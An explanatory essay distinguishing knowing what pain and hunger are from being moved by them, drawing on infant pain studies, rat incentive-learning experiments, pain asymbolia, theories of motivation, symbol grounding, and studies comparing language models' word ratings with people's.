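# Knowing what pain is and being moved by it: semantic grounding and motivational anchoring in arguments about embodied values

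## What is the difference between knowing what pain is and being moved by it?

Knowing what pain is and being moved by it are different capacities, but arguments about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could have human-like values often treat them as one. A doctor could identify the damaged nerve, predict how bad the pain will be overnight and know which drug would help, yet go home without prescribing it because the doctor is indifferent to the patient's suffering. A newborn, conversely, jerks its foot away from a pin without knowing what pain is.

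The doctor has semantic grounding, which is whatever connects a word or an internal representation to what it is about, so that an agent knows what pain or hunger is. But the doctor lacks motivational anchoring, at least toward this patient. Motivational anchoring is whatever makes a represented state, such as someone's pain, count for or against an action when an agent decides what to do.

"Where this patient is concerned" matters because the same doctor would see a dentist about their own toothache. Anchoring attaches to particular states, and a stranger's pain is a different state from one's own. Being moved by pain also doesn't guarantee acting on it. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a paper on whether language models have anything like pleasant and unpleasant states, describes the motivation that comes with such states as defeasible, since stronger motives often outweigh it. A dentist who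 hates hurting people still drills, but would choose a painless drill at the same price. The indifferent doctor would have no reason to prefer one. The doctor is invented, but *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a paper on psychopathy, reports a similar proposal that people with psychopathy may tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it.

For *The relationship between nociceptive brain activity, spinal reflex withdrawal and behaviour*, Hartley, Goksan and colleagues (2015) pressed a pinprick device against the heels of babies less than ten days old, too lightly to damage tissue. The leg visibly withdrew, by spinal reflex rather than by choice, in 33% of trials at the weakest force and 73% at the strongest. Brain activity specific to harmful stimuli also increased with the force.

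*Conditioning and Hyperalgesia in Newborns Exposed to Repeated Heel Lances* (Taddio, Shah and colleagues, 2002) compared 21 babies of mothers with diabetes, whose heels hospital staff had lanced repeatedly in the first day or so of life to check their blood sugar, with 21 babies without that history. Each baby later had a hand cleaned before a blood draw. The median baby in the lanced group grimaced for 22% of the cleaning, while the median baby in the other group did not grimace. Taddio and colleagues concluded that the lanced babies had learned to anticipate pain. Those babies also reacted more strongly to the needle, so heightened sensitivity may explain part of the grimacing. Under either explanation, experience changed how the babies responded without their first needing a concept of pain.

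Children acquire the concept of pain much later, and gradually. *A Child's Concept of Pain* (Pate, Hush and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a child's understanding of what pain is, what it is for and which biological processes underlie it. Many adults would struggle to meet that standard. According to *Bringing It All Together*, a review of how to measure children's satisfaction with pain treatment, children say "ow" as early as 17 months and most understand the meaning of pain by six, though some still have difficulty at eleven. The rows of the table below are therefore simplified.

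| | Pain counts in choices | Pain does not count in choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the concept of pain** | A parent who sees a child burn a hand and runs for cold water | The doctor who understands the patient's pain and does not care |
| **Lacks the concept of pain** | The newborn who recoils from the pin | A pocket calculator |

### Felt quality, and other names for the same ideas

The table leaves out a third matter, which is what it feels like to be in pain or hungry. In ordinary speech, this feeling is mainly what people mean by pain or hunger. The International Association for the Study of Pain officially defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind associated with actual or potential tissue damage. The notes to the definition add that people learn the concept of pain through their lives, and that a creature unable to report pain may still be in pain.

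People can know a good deal about pain even if they have hardly ever felt it. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) tested patients born insensitive to pain. Their ratings of painful situations described in words did not differ from other people's, but they gave lower and more variable ratings to video clips of injuries in which nobody visibly reacted, so the missing experience did affect some of their judgments. People can also feel pain without being moved by it. In pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain lesions, patients say they feel pain but act as if it did not matter, although Duval and Klein (2025) show that philosophers still dispute what these patients experience.

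Some philosophers would not treat felt quality as a separate item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* describes a functionalist position on which the unpleasantness of pain may consist in the role pain plays in driving thought and behaviour. A system moved by its own damage in the right ways would then feel something unpleasant, though if the position is wrong, a system could know about pain and act on it while feeling nothing.

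"Motivational anchoring" is a convenient label for an idea that writers name in different ways, and their terms don't match exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers of pain describe one side of pain as sensory, perceptual or informational and the other as affective, motivational, evaluative or imperative. Psychologists speak of valence, the character of a state or representation as good or bad for whoever has it. *Do bots feel bad?* cites a distinction by the psychologists Itkes and Kron between "semantic valence", stored knowledge about how good or bad something is, and "affective valence", a pleasant or unpleasant response as it happens. Affective valence includes both how something feels and being moved by it. Knowing that pain is bad requires only semantic valence, so the indifferent doctor can know it without being moved.

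Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define grounding as the mechanism by which symbols gain meaning, and then argue that an agent can tell good states from bad ones only through grounding. Because they use the word for both meaning and motivation, "the system is ungrounded" could mean either that the system doesn't know what pain is or that it has no stake in avoiding it.

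Most of the literature on grounding concerns meaning alone. It goes back to a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. If someone who knows no language has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, every definition leads to more words, and it seems they could keep looking words up forever without learning what any of them refers to. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) restate the puzzle for language models, which compute over long lists of numbers (vectors) instead of symbols. They distinguish five notions of grounding: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. The central one, in their view, is referential grounding, which connects an internal state to the thing in the world it is about. None of the five concerns whether a representation moves anyone to act.

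### How a system learns to predict and how it learns to act

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, before anyone trains it to behave in a chosen way. Given the words "she touched the stove and cried out in", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program compares that prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "pain" slightly more likely there. Over an enormous body of text, the model learns to associate pain with burns, crying, aspirin and pulling a hand back. To predict well, it may also form a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what would follow from an action.

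Nothing in this procedure ranks one outcome above another. As Ma and Narayanan put it, a purely predictive model captures the patterns among symbols but does not order them into good and bad. The model is correct to predict "pain" after text about a hot stove, but it would score no better if the stove had been cold. However, human text often describes people avoiding pain, so a model that predicts such people well may produce behaviour that looks like theirs.

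In reinforcement learning, a system acts, and the training program uses a reward signal to make some of its actions more likely and others less likely. Developers can write a rule that assigns the reward, or they can have people judge the system's behaviour. Ma and Narayanan point to the second method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a way of supplying the ordering that prediction lacks. People say which of two answers is better, and training shifts the model toward the preferred kind. The reward can be just a number that the training procedure uses to strengthen some of the system's computations and weaken others, and the system need not want the reward or even represent it.

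### The baby and the juice

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in a 2022 post, applies this picture to people. The podcast AXRP (2023), in an interview with Pope, introduced it as a perspective on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue acceptable aims) that looks for similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, states the core claim that human values are influences on decision-making, called shards, that past reinforcement formed and particular contexts activate.

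Pope and Turner give the example of a baby who comes to value juice. At first the baby gets juice more or less by luck. Sugar on the tongue activates reward circuitry that the genome wired in advance. That circuitry responds only to simple sensory cues and contains no representation of juice or pouches. It strengthens whatever computations were running shortly before the sip, including those that moved the baby's hand toward the pouch. Those computations are then more likely to run the next time the baby sees a pouch.

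The introductory overview *Shard Theory*, which uses a lollipop as its example, suggests that the rule could be as crude as reinforcing everything that was newly active in the last thirty seconds. This also reinforces random twitches, but they don't reliably lead to sugar, so they gain little over time. The computations that do lead to sugar grow stronger and link up. The baby learns to move around in search of the pouch and later to model where it might be. By then the juice shard uses the child's world model, and the child can want juice that is out of sight behind a refrigerator door.

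So the child ends up valuing juice, which is not the same as valuing reward. *Shard Theory* illustrates this with heroin, which most people avoid even though they know it would powerfully activate their reward circuitry. According to the theory, their existing shards steer them away from heroin because taking it would build up a drug-seeking shard at the others' expense.

The overview argues that reward arrives too rarely to teach a complex mind everything it needs, so a predictive process must run alongside reinforcement, something like guessing what is at the edge of vision before looking. Prediction supplies most of the knowledge, and reinforcement ties parts of it to action. The overview adds that a shard can respond only to something the network already represents. If so, some representation has to come before anchoring.

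*Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, an appraisal of the theory from psychology and neuroscience, disagrees, arguing that people can learn to want a thing that is not a concept in their world model, and that the conditioning need not create one. Much of this disagreement depends on how much a concept has to contain. A detector for bright red discs is enough to start a lollipop shard, but it is far from knowing what a lollipop is. The appraisal also notes that people get most of the concepts behind their long-term plans from others, by being told or by watching, so human values are not built from bodily reward alone.

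Shard-theoretic optimism is the view that training can plausibly give AI systems acceptable values, because human values form from crude reward signals. It goes further than shard theory itself, a hypothesis about learning that the overview describes as unlikely to succeed.

### Two readings of "it has no body"

Embodiment is relevant here because a child feels pain, hunger and touch before it knows any words, while a language model starts from text. In the weakest sense, embodiment means having a body with sensors and effectors. Stronger versions require a body that can be damaged and must be maintained. Such a body has interoception, the sensing of its own internal condition (hunger, thirst, heartbeat), and homeostasis, which keeps variables such as energy and temperature within the range needed to survive.

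"It has no body, so its values are not like ours" can mean two things. On one reading, a system that has never been hungry or hurt cannot acquire the concepts, so any value it had about suffering would concern only the word. On the other, the system may understand suffering as well as the doctor does, but nothing in how it was made gives suffering any weight in what it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to the first reading by arguing that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Ma and Narayanan reply to the second by treating survival as one difficult goal among many and arguing that external feedback can supply others. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument does not address the second reading.

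Tests of knowledge bear on the first reading. They check whether a system trained on text can rank injuries by how much they hurt, tell a wince from a smile in an unfamiliar description, or predict what a hungry person will do, and whether anything inside it tracks these differences. The patients born insensitive to pain provide a human comparison. High scores would not show that a system is moved by pain, because the indifferent doctor could also score well.

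Testing the second reading requires evidence from choices. One test is to attach pain to one of two otherwise equal options, give no instruction about it, and see whether the system's choice shifts, and whether it shifts further as the pain gets worse. A better test is to alter the system's internal representation of pain and see whether the choice changes with it. *Do bots feel bad?* applies a similar standard to a reported "valence axis" inside language models, a direction in their internal activity that other researchers had taken to separate good from bad. It found little evidence that the axis made the models seek more or less of anything. An axis like that could be knowledge of what is good and bad, which the first reading denies, without being a motive.

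The argument often also concerns value robustness, which is how well a system's values keep guiding it in new situations, under pressure and after further training. A single choice in a low-pressure test is little evidence of robustness. Having a body doesn't guarantee it either, since the indifferent doctor has a body and a lifetime of aches but still leaves the patient without the drug.

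## Do knowing and being moved come apart in animals and people?

The indifferent doctor is an invented example. A real case would require an experiment that changes what moves an animal without changing what it knows, or a patient in whom an injury has done the same. The clearest such experiment used rats and extremely salty water.

### The lever that predicted salt

For *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted each of 12 rats with a tube that delivered liquid into its mouth. From time to time, a metal lever came out of one wall with a sound, and then the rat got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall came out before a squirt of sugar water, and nothing followed a third lever. Pressing the levers had no effect on what the rats received. After at least 50 pairings, the rats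 nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with a hormone and a diuretic that together mimic the brain signals of severe salt shortage, a state laboratory rats normally never experience. The next day they presented the levers again, this time without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the other two levers did not change.

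None of the rats had tasted the salt water since the injections, so they could not have learned that it now tasted good. When the squirts resumed later that day, the rats mostly licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as they do for sugar, and gaped in disgust less than half as much as before. Once their salt balance had recovered, the rats lost interest in the lever and partly went back to avoiding it.

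The lever now attracted the rats, though it still predicted the same intense salty taste, which they must have remembered. If training had left them with only a bad association with the lever, an appetite for salt would not have changed their response, and they would have kept away. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, make this argument in computational terms. A system that only stores how good or bad a cue has been so far would still have given the lever a negative value on the day of the test. The rats needed to remember which taste the lever predicted, and their bodily state then determined the value of that taste.

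Robinson and Berridge also looked for signs of this in the brains of 21 other rats by measuring Fos, a protein that neurons produce after a burst of activity. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, Fos was about 1,700% higher in rats that had both the salt appetite and the lever than in rats in their normal state. According to Dayan and Berridge, the appetite alone produced at most a third of that increase. The exact percentages are unreliable because the 21 rats were split across four conditions, but the pattern matches the behaviour.

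The state may not have been entirely new to the rats. In *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Steven Byrnes suggests that the rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and that their feed probably tasted slightly salty. If so, they could have generalised from experience, though Byrnes thinks a built-in response is more likely. Robinson and Berridge add that learning to like the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive, although the lever that predicted nothing did not become attractive.

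### Why a full rat keeps pressing for food

The salt lever experiment did not test whether an animal that knows what an action brings will perform it as soon as its body needs the result, because gnawing the lever had never brought the rats salt. When Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues studied actions that did bring a reward, they found that a change of need often had no effect at first.

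*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes the basic result, which came from Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. Balleine then let some of them eat their fill and tested the rats with the lever again, this time without pellets. The full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones, unless they had previously eaten those pellets when full. *Animal emotion*, a review of emotion across species, reports that rats trained when they weren't hungry also did not press more once they were hungry, unless they had already eaten the food when hungry. An animal has to consume a food or drink in a given bodily state to learn what it is worth in that state, a process Dickinson and Balleine call incentive learning.

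Lopez and colleagues found the same for thirst. They let 32 rats taste a flavoured drink, half while thirsty and half while not, then trained them all to press a lever for it while thirsty. On the test day, half of each group were thirsty and half had drunk as much water as they liked, and pressing the lever delivered no drink. The table shows their presses that day as a percentage of those in the last training session.

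| First taste of the drink | Tested thirsty | Tested not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| While thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| While not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

Only the 40% group differed reliably from the rest. Those rats had already tasted the drink while not thirsty, and only they cut back when thirst was gone. In a second experiment, 36 rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another, having tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while not. When tested without thirst, they cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had tasted while not thirsty. So they knew which action led to which drink, and they used that knowledge once they had learned what the drink was worth when they weren't thirsty.

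This complicates the lesson of the salt experiment. In both cases the rats knew what to expect and their bodily needs had changed. The salt-hungry rats responded at once, but the full rats kept working for food they had little use for. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, conclude that needs act directly on responses to cues but affect goal-directed actions only through a value the animal has learned by consuming the reward. People's values show up mostly in what they plan and choose, which is closer to pressing a lever for food than to gnawing a cue. Knowledge and a bodily need are apparently not always enough to guide behaviour of that kind.

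Byrnes thinks that timing may explain much of the difference. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the squirt came the moment it withdrew. A rat that pressed for food still had to walk to a food tray and lift a flap. Balleine noticed in his original study that lifting the flap did not require incentive learning. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever but didn't go into the tray. So the prospect of food moved the same rat at the lever but not a few steps later at the tray. Byrnes allows that the flap may simply have smelled of food.

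Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how someone can pursue something because of the value it used to have for them, even after their body has learned to reject it.

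A need can also drive an action without the animal using what it knows about that action. In a 1983 experiment that Byrnes describes, Dickinson and Nicholas gave rats salt water and plain water. One group had to press a lever for the salt water and got the plain water free, while the other group had the reverse. When the experimenters later made the rats hungry for salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often. How much they pressed depended on how much salt water they had encountered there, but not on whether the lever had produced it. An observer who saw only the first group would probably have concluded that they were pressing to get salt.

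When a full rat eats a pellet, it may learn a fact, that pellets aren't worth much on a full stomach. Its earlier pressing would then have come from a gap in its knowledge. Burton and Balleine favour a different account, in which eating links the food's taste and texture to an emotional response, and that link gives the food its value as a goal. On their account, the rat acquires motivational anchoring. These experiments can't fully separate the two accounts, but they show that learning what an action leads to is a different step from learning what the result is worth, and that an animal can do one without the other.

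### People who report pain and don't mind it

Philosophers have given a lot of attention to pain asymbolia, a very rare condition, because patients who have it, unlike rats, can say what they know. The psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case in 1928. According to the report quoted in *Pain suffering and the self*, their patient reacted weakly or not at all when they pricked, pinched or struck her, and she never tried to get away.

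*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases of pain asymbolia. Schilder alone recorded eleven between 1928 and 1930, according to *Pain asymbolia*, a German review. The most detailed modern report, which Marcelo Berthier and colleagues published in 1988, covers six stroke patients.

*Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014) summarizes reports on pain asymbolia. Berthier's six patients did not withdraw from painful stimuli or wince, and some smiled or laughed, but their hearts still sped up and they sweated. Asymbolic patients also say that they feel pain, and some call the stimuli painful, though they add that it doesn't bother them. They had felt pain normally for many years before the brain damage, and Bain thinks they still grasp the concept of pain.

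Their indifference extends to threats as well as pain. They failed to react when investigators came at them with hammers, knives and needles, and most of Berthier's patients did nothing when warned that something painful was coming. One man recognised the horn of a lorry bearing down on him but didn't respond, and was almost run over.

The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought that ordinary pain has several components, and that people with pain asymbolia still have the sensation but lack the component that makes it unpleasant and gives it motivational force. Aydede's review of Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, published under the same title, reports his description of such a patient as someone who "feels pain" but is not "in pain". Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that the patients' relationship to pain has changed because they have lost a general capacity to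 care about their bodily integrity. On this view, their case shows nothing about what pain itself is made of.

Bain borrows a comparison with a burglar alarm. On Grahek's account, the system detects the intruder but the alarm never sounds. On Klein's, the alarm sounds but nobody responds. On Bain's own account, which draws on both, the alarm stays silent because the owner no longer cares about the house. He argues that pain is unpleasant because we experience damage to the body as bad, and that a patient who does not care about their body cannot experience damage that way.

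Bain mainly compares how much each account explains. Grahek's account, on which part of pain is missing, cannot explain why someone ignores a lorry. Klein's account can, but Bain doubts that it can explain why a patient leaves a hand in scalding water. If the pain were as unpleasant as anyone else's, it ought to make the patient pull away whether or not they cared about the hand. Klein also has to explain away the patients' denial that the pain is unpleasant.

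Bain's account also has a problem, since one of Schilder and Stengel's patients still drank when thirsty and so had not entirely stopped caring about the body. Bain replies that caring about damage may be separate from caring about the body's needs. One patient is weak evidence for that distinction, but it would fit the earlier point that anchoring attaches to particular states, so that a person could lose it for pain and keep it for thirst.

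The evidence for all this is thin, as Bain himself says. There are few detailed reports, and they are old and contain exceptions. One of Berthier's patients responded to visual threats, and one of Stengel's grimaced. Some researchers have also used the word "asymbolia" for people who feel no pain at all.

It is also unclear which brain damage causes asymbolia. Most accounts attribute it to damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the lesions in Berthier's 1988 patients often extended into neighbouring areas and that no later study had replicated the finding. The patient it describes had extensive damage to the insula on both sides of the brain and still responded emotionally to pain. This is evidence against the usual explanation, but it doesn't show that Berthier's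 patients were misdescribed.

Griffith and Kind, in *Pain asymbolia is not pain* (2023), argue that the reports don't establish that these patients feel pain. They point to two patients in a 1948 report who said repeatedly that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. If they are right, asymbolia is not an example of pain without unpleasantness.

Pain asymbolia could still be an example of knowing without being moved, because the patient only has to understand pain and danger, not feel pain. The man who recognised the lorry's horn is still a case of this kind. A more serious worry is that some patients may not have understood what was said to them. Schilder and Stengel's first patient had sensory aphasia, which impairs the understanding of speech, so she may have failed to react to a spoken warning only because she didn't understand it. The best evidence comes from the few patients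 who could follow what the investigators said.

Bain, following Klein, notes that people who cannot feel pain at all still try to avoid injury. Asymbolic patients, by contrast, appear to feel pain but are not moved by it. If both descriptions are right, feeling pain is neither necessary nor sufficient for being motivated to protect one's body.

### Beliefs, judgements and commands

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether a belief can motivate someone without a desire. The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, says it can't. On this view, believing that there is water in the fridge leads someone to go to the kitchen only if they want a drink. The salt experiment fits this theory well, because a new appetite reversed the behaviour while the expectation stayed the same.

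The lever experiments fit the Humean view less neatly. The full rats had the relevant belief and their need for food had changed, yet they pressed the lever as before. A Humean can reply that a bodily need is not a desire, and that the rats' desire was the value they had stored for the food. An opponent can call that stored value a belief about how good the food is, which would mean that a belief moved the rats. Their behaviour is compatible with both descriptions.

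Motivational internalists hold that some judgements necessarily motivate the person who makes them. The usual example is a moral judgement. On this view, someone who sincerely judges that they ought to help a stranger must be at least somewhat inclined to help, even if they are too lazy to do it. Internalism conflicts with the Humean theory only if such judgements are beliefs, so some philosophers accept both by treating moral judgements as something closer to desires.

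The indifferent doctor is compatible with internalism, because "this patient is in pain" is not a judgment about what anyone ought to do. Internalism would face a difficulty if the doctor sincerely added "and I ought to prescribe the drug" but still had no inclination to do it. An internalist would have to say that the doctor was only repeating what other people call a duty. The same dispute arises about real people over the proposal that people with psychopathy can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it, and internalists can give the same answer. Either way, they need not claim that a person who can recognise pain, explain it and predict its effects must care about it.

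Two other theories build motivation into pain itself, so they may seem to close the gap between knowing what pain is and being moved by it. Imperativists say that pain contains a command. In Klein's version, which Bain discusses, the pain of a sprained ankle contains a command to stop putting weight on the ankle. Evaluativists, including Bain, say that unpleasant pain represents damage to the body and represents it as bad. On both theories, unpleasant pain can motivate without an additional desire to be rid of it.

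Asymbolia doesn't clearly favour either theory. Bain argues that it supports evaluativism, because a lack of care for the body would explain why damage no longer seems bad to patients, but not why a command should disappear. But Martínez's *Grahek-Style Imperativism* sketches a version of imperativism that keeps Grahek's main insights about patients with asymbolia.

Both of these theories are about being in pain. So even if one of them is true and pain is motivating by nature, it doesn't follow that a person must be moved by pain to know what it is. Bain's definition requires the person to be undergoing a bodily experience, and Klein's requires an experience that issues a command. Someone who reads about pain in a textbook or diagnoses it in a patient need not be having either experience. A doctor can know that a patient's ankle "commands" the patient to sit down without receiving any command,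 just as a passer-by who hears a sergeant order a soldier to halt can understand the order and keep walking.

Bain makes a similar distinction within evaluativism. He says a person can believe that damage to someone else's body is bad without caring about it, but he thinks the experience of being struck by the badness of damage to one's own body depends on caring. He also treats this kind of care as not requiring concepts, so a newborn's pain could represent a pricked heel as bad before the baby has any idea what pain is.

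## How much about pain and hunger can be learned from text alone?

Almost everyone who can explain what pain is has also felt it. A language model has only what people have written about pain, in medical textbooks, novels, complaints about dentists and advice on treating burns. If text cannot teach a system what pain and hunger are, then an AI without a body will not understand them, regardless of whether it cares about them.

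### Why words might not be enough

The argument that text is not enough starts from the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". A calculator's "7" means seven only because people read it that way. Similarly, someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would find each word defined by other words they don't understand. Harnad answered that some symbols have to connect to the world through the senses, and that others can then get their meaning from definitions. On this view, someone who has had a stomach ache can learn from a description what appendicitis is like, but no description could have taught them what an ache is.

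Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT. Learning from definitions works only for a learner who has already connected enough words to things by seeing and handling them. ChatGPT has never done that, so in Harnad's view it does not understand what it writes, however good the writing is. (Byrnes uses "symbol grounding" for a different problem, how a brain attaches motivation to concepts it has learned.)

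In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models, using an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus becomes so good at predicting their messages that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have no useful answer, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

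Language models now handle requests like that easily because their training text contains plenty about bears and sticks, so the octopus example was a poor guide to what a system can do with enough text. But Bender and Koller's conclusion rests mainly on their definition of meaning. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) quotes them as defining it as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Giving good advice about bears doesn't prove that a model has grasped that relation.

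### Borrowing a connection to the world

Pavlick, who thinks the question is still open, points out that many linguists and cognitive scientists don't define meaning by communication. On one rival theory, conceptual role semantics, a word gets its meaning mostly from its place in a web of thoughts and inferences. For example, nobody has met "the first baby born on 1st July 2037", so people understand the phrase from its definition alone. Text contains much of the web around "pain": injuries cause it, aspirin dulls it, and people complain about it and try to make it stop.

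Even if a word needs a connection to the world, a speaker can get that connection from other people. Pavlick gives the example of her paternal grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Readers who have never seen her can refer to her by name because they learned the name from someone who knew her. A model that learns "hungry" from text by people who have been hungry gets the word's connection to hunger in the same way.

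This makes reference easy to achieve, perhaps too easy to show much about what a model has learned. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when using the word "elm", because other speakers can tell the difference. In the same way, a model's word "hunger" could refer to hunger even if the model had learned almost nothing about it.

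Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that referential grounding does not require a body, but that it does require more than a chain of speakers. In their view, a model's internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training shaped it to do so, for instance through human feedback. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by exploiting text that people have already grounded. Much of this dispute is over whether a connection to the world borrowed from people counts as grounding. Neither view establishes how much a model can learn about pain from text, which is a question for experiments.

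### What people blind from birth know about colour

People blind from birth learn about colour mostly from what others tell them. According to research cited in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), they can represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. Xie and Alanwar report, however, that blind and sighted people largely agree about what animals look like but agree least about the animals' colours, possibly because sighted people seldom mention a colour that everyone present can see.

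Language models show a similar mix of success and failure. Pavlick and a colleague tested whether models could match colour words to positions in a space of colours from a few examples. A model that has learned from text how colours relate to one another should be able to use those examples to place other colours, just as a hiker who learns which way north and east are can work out south and west. The largest models did much better than chance, though far from perfectly. Given the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red, they could pick out the right word for distant colours such as navy.

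So a learner can acquire much of the structure of a sensory domain from language. But blind people have other senses and know from experience what it is like to sense something, while a text-only model has no senses. The patients born insensitive to pain are a closer comparison for pain, and their ratings of painful situations described in words matched other people's. But they too had bodies and could see, touch and get hungry.

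### Rating thousands of words

Xu and colleagues compared language models with people on many kinds of knowledge, using two large collections of human word ratings. One came from 829 people and the other from 3,500, and they had 4,442 words in common. Some ratings covered properties such as valence (how good or bad the thing a word names is), arousal and how easy it is to imagine. Others covered how strongly people experience the thing through each of six senses, including interoception, or through actions with five parts of the body.

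The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. When the researchers asked the models how much they experienced something by sensing or moving, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. They measured each model's agreement with people by a correlation, where 1 means the model and the human average put the words in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

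On valence, the correlation was 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.87 for Gemini and 0.78 for PaLM. The models did worse on the senses and worst on bodily actions. The study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), covers only the OpenAI models and gives medians. GPT-4's median correlation was 0.77 on the non-bodily dimensions and 0.57 on the senses and actions together, while GPT-3.5's medians were 0.64 and 0.35. Where the preprint and the published version both give a GPT-4 correlation for a dimension, the figures differ by at most 0.01.

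On interoception, the sense that matters most for hunger, GPT-4's ratings agreed with an individual person's about as well as two people's ratings agreed with each other. The other three models did far worse. The comparison used only 105 pairs of people, and it is fairly easy to do well on. A model can do so by rating "hungry" as something people feel inside their bodies more than "table", which takes little knowledge of what hunger involves.

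It is also unclear why GPT-4 did so much better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and Xu and colleagues found that its advantage was greatest on dimensions related to vision. But nobody can see hunger directly in a photograph, and the companies have disclosed too little about their models to rule out other causes. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) suggests a further complication, that language may already carry a lot of sensory information. People write down what they see, taste and feel, so a model trained only on text has had indirect access to their senses.

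Xu and colleagues tested the OpenAI models in May and June 2023, more than three years ago. Leading models tested in 2026 agree closely with people about which words involve colour, taste or touch, but they are still weak on movement. Some of that weakness may arise because people agree less with one another about movement. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026), people rated words in sentences, and each person's ratings correlated with the rest of the group's at about 0.64 for the senses but only 0.47 for actions. GPT-4 matched people reasonably well on this task, where the same word could call for different ratings in different sentences.

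In the valence results, a model that rates "agony" as very bad has shown only semantic valence. The models were asked what people think, and giving a low rating had no consequences for them. Even a perfect correlation between ratings cannot show that agony's badness moves a system to act.

### What comes to mind without prompting

In a rating task, the experimenter names the dimension to be rated. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) examined what models bring up when the experimenter doesn't name one. It tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract words such as "justice". The paper uses "grounding" to mean the kinds of experience that people draw on to make sense of a word. For example, someone thinking about art might bring up a painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and the idea of creativity.

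In the main experiment, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, following the instructions given to human participants in an earlier study. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, internal states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations. The researchers could then check whether the nouns that led people to list feelings also led the models to list feelings.

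The models' responses mostly didn't match people's. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. All the models produced more verbal associations than people did and fewer properties tied to emotions and internal states. Larger models were no better. The top two were Llama 3.1 70B and the small Qwen3 8B, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave similar results.

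The same 21 models then rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including emotion, taste and smell, and morality. They did much better on this task, where larger models generally outperformed smaller ones.

| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties of 236 other abstract words | 0.36 | 0.91 |
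| Rating 751 nouns on named dimensions | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The gap on the rating task may be even smaller than the table suggests. An appendix to the paper gives the ceiling as 0.78 instead of 0.89, with ceilings for individual dimensions ranging from 0.62 to 0.91, which makes an average of 0.89 seem unlikely. If 0.78 is right, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model, agreed with people almost as closely as another group of people would have.
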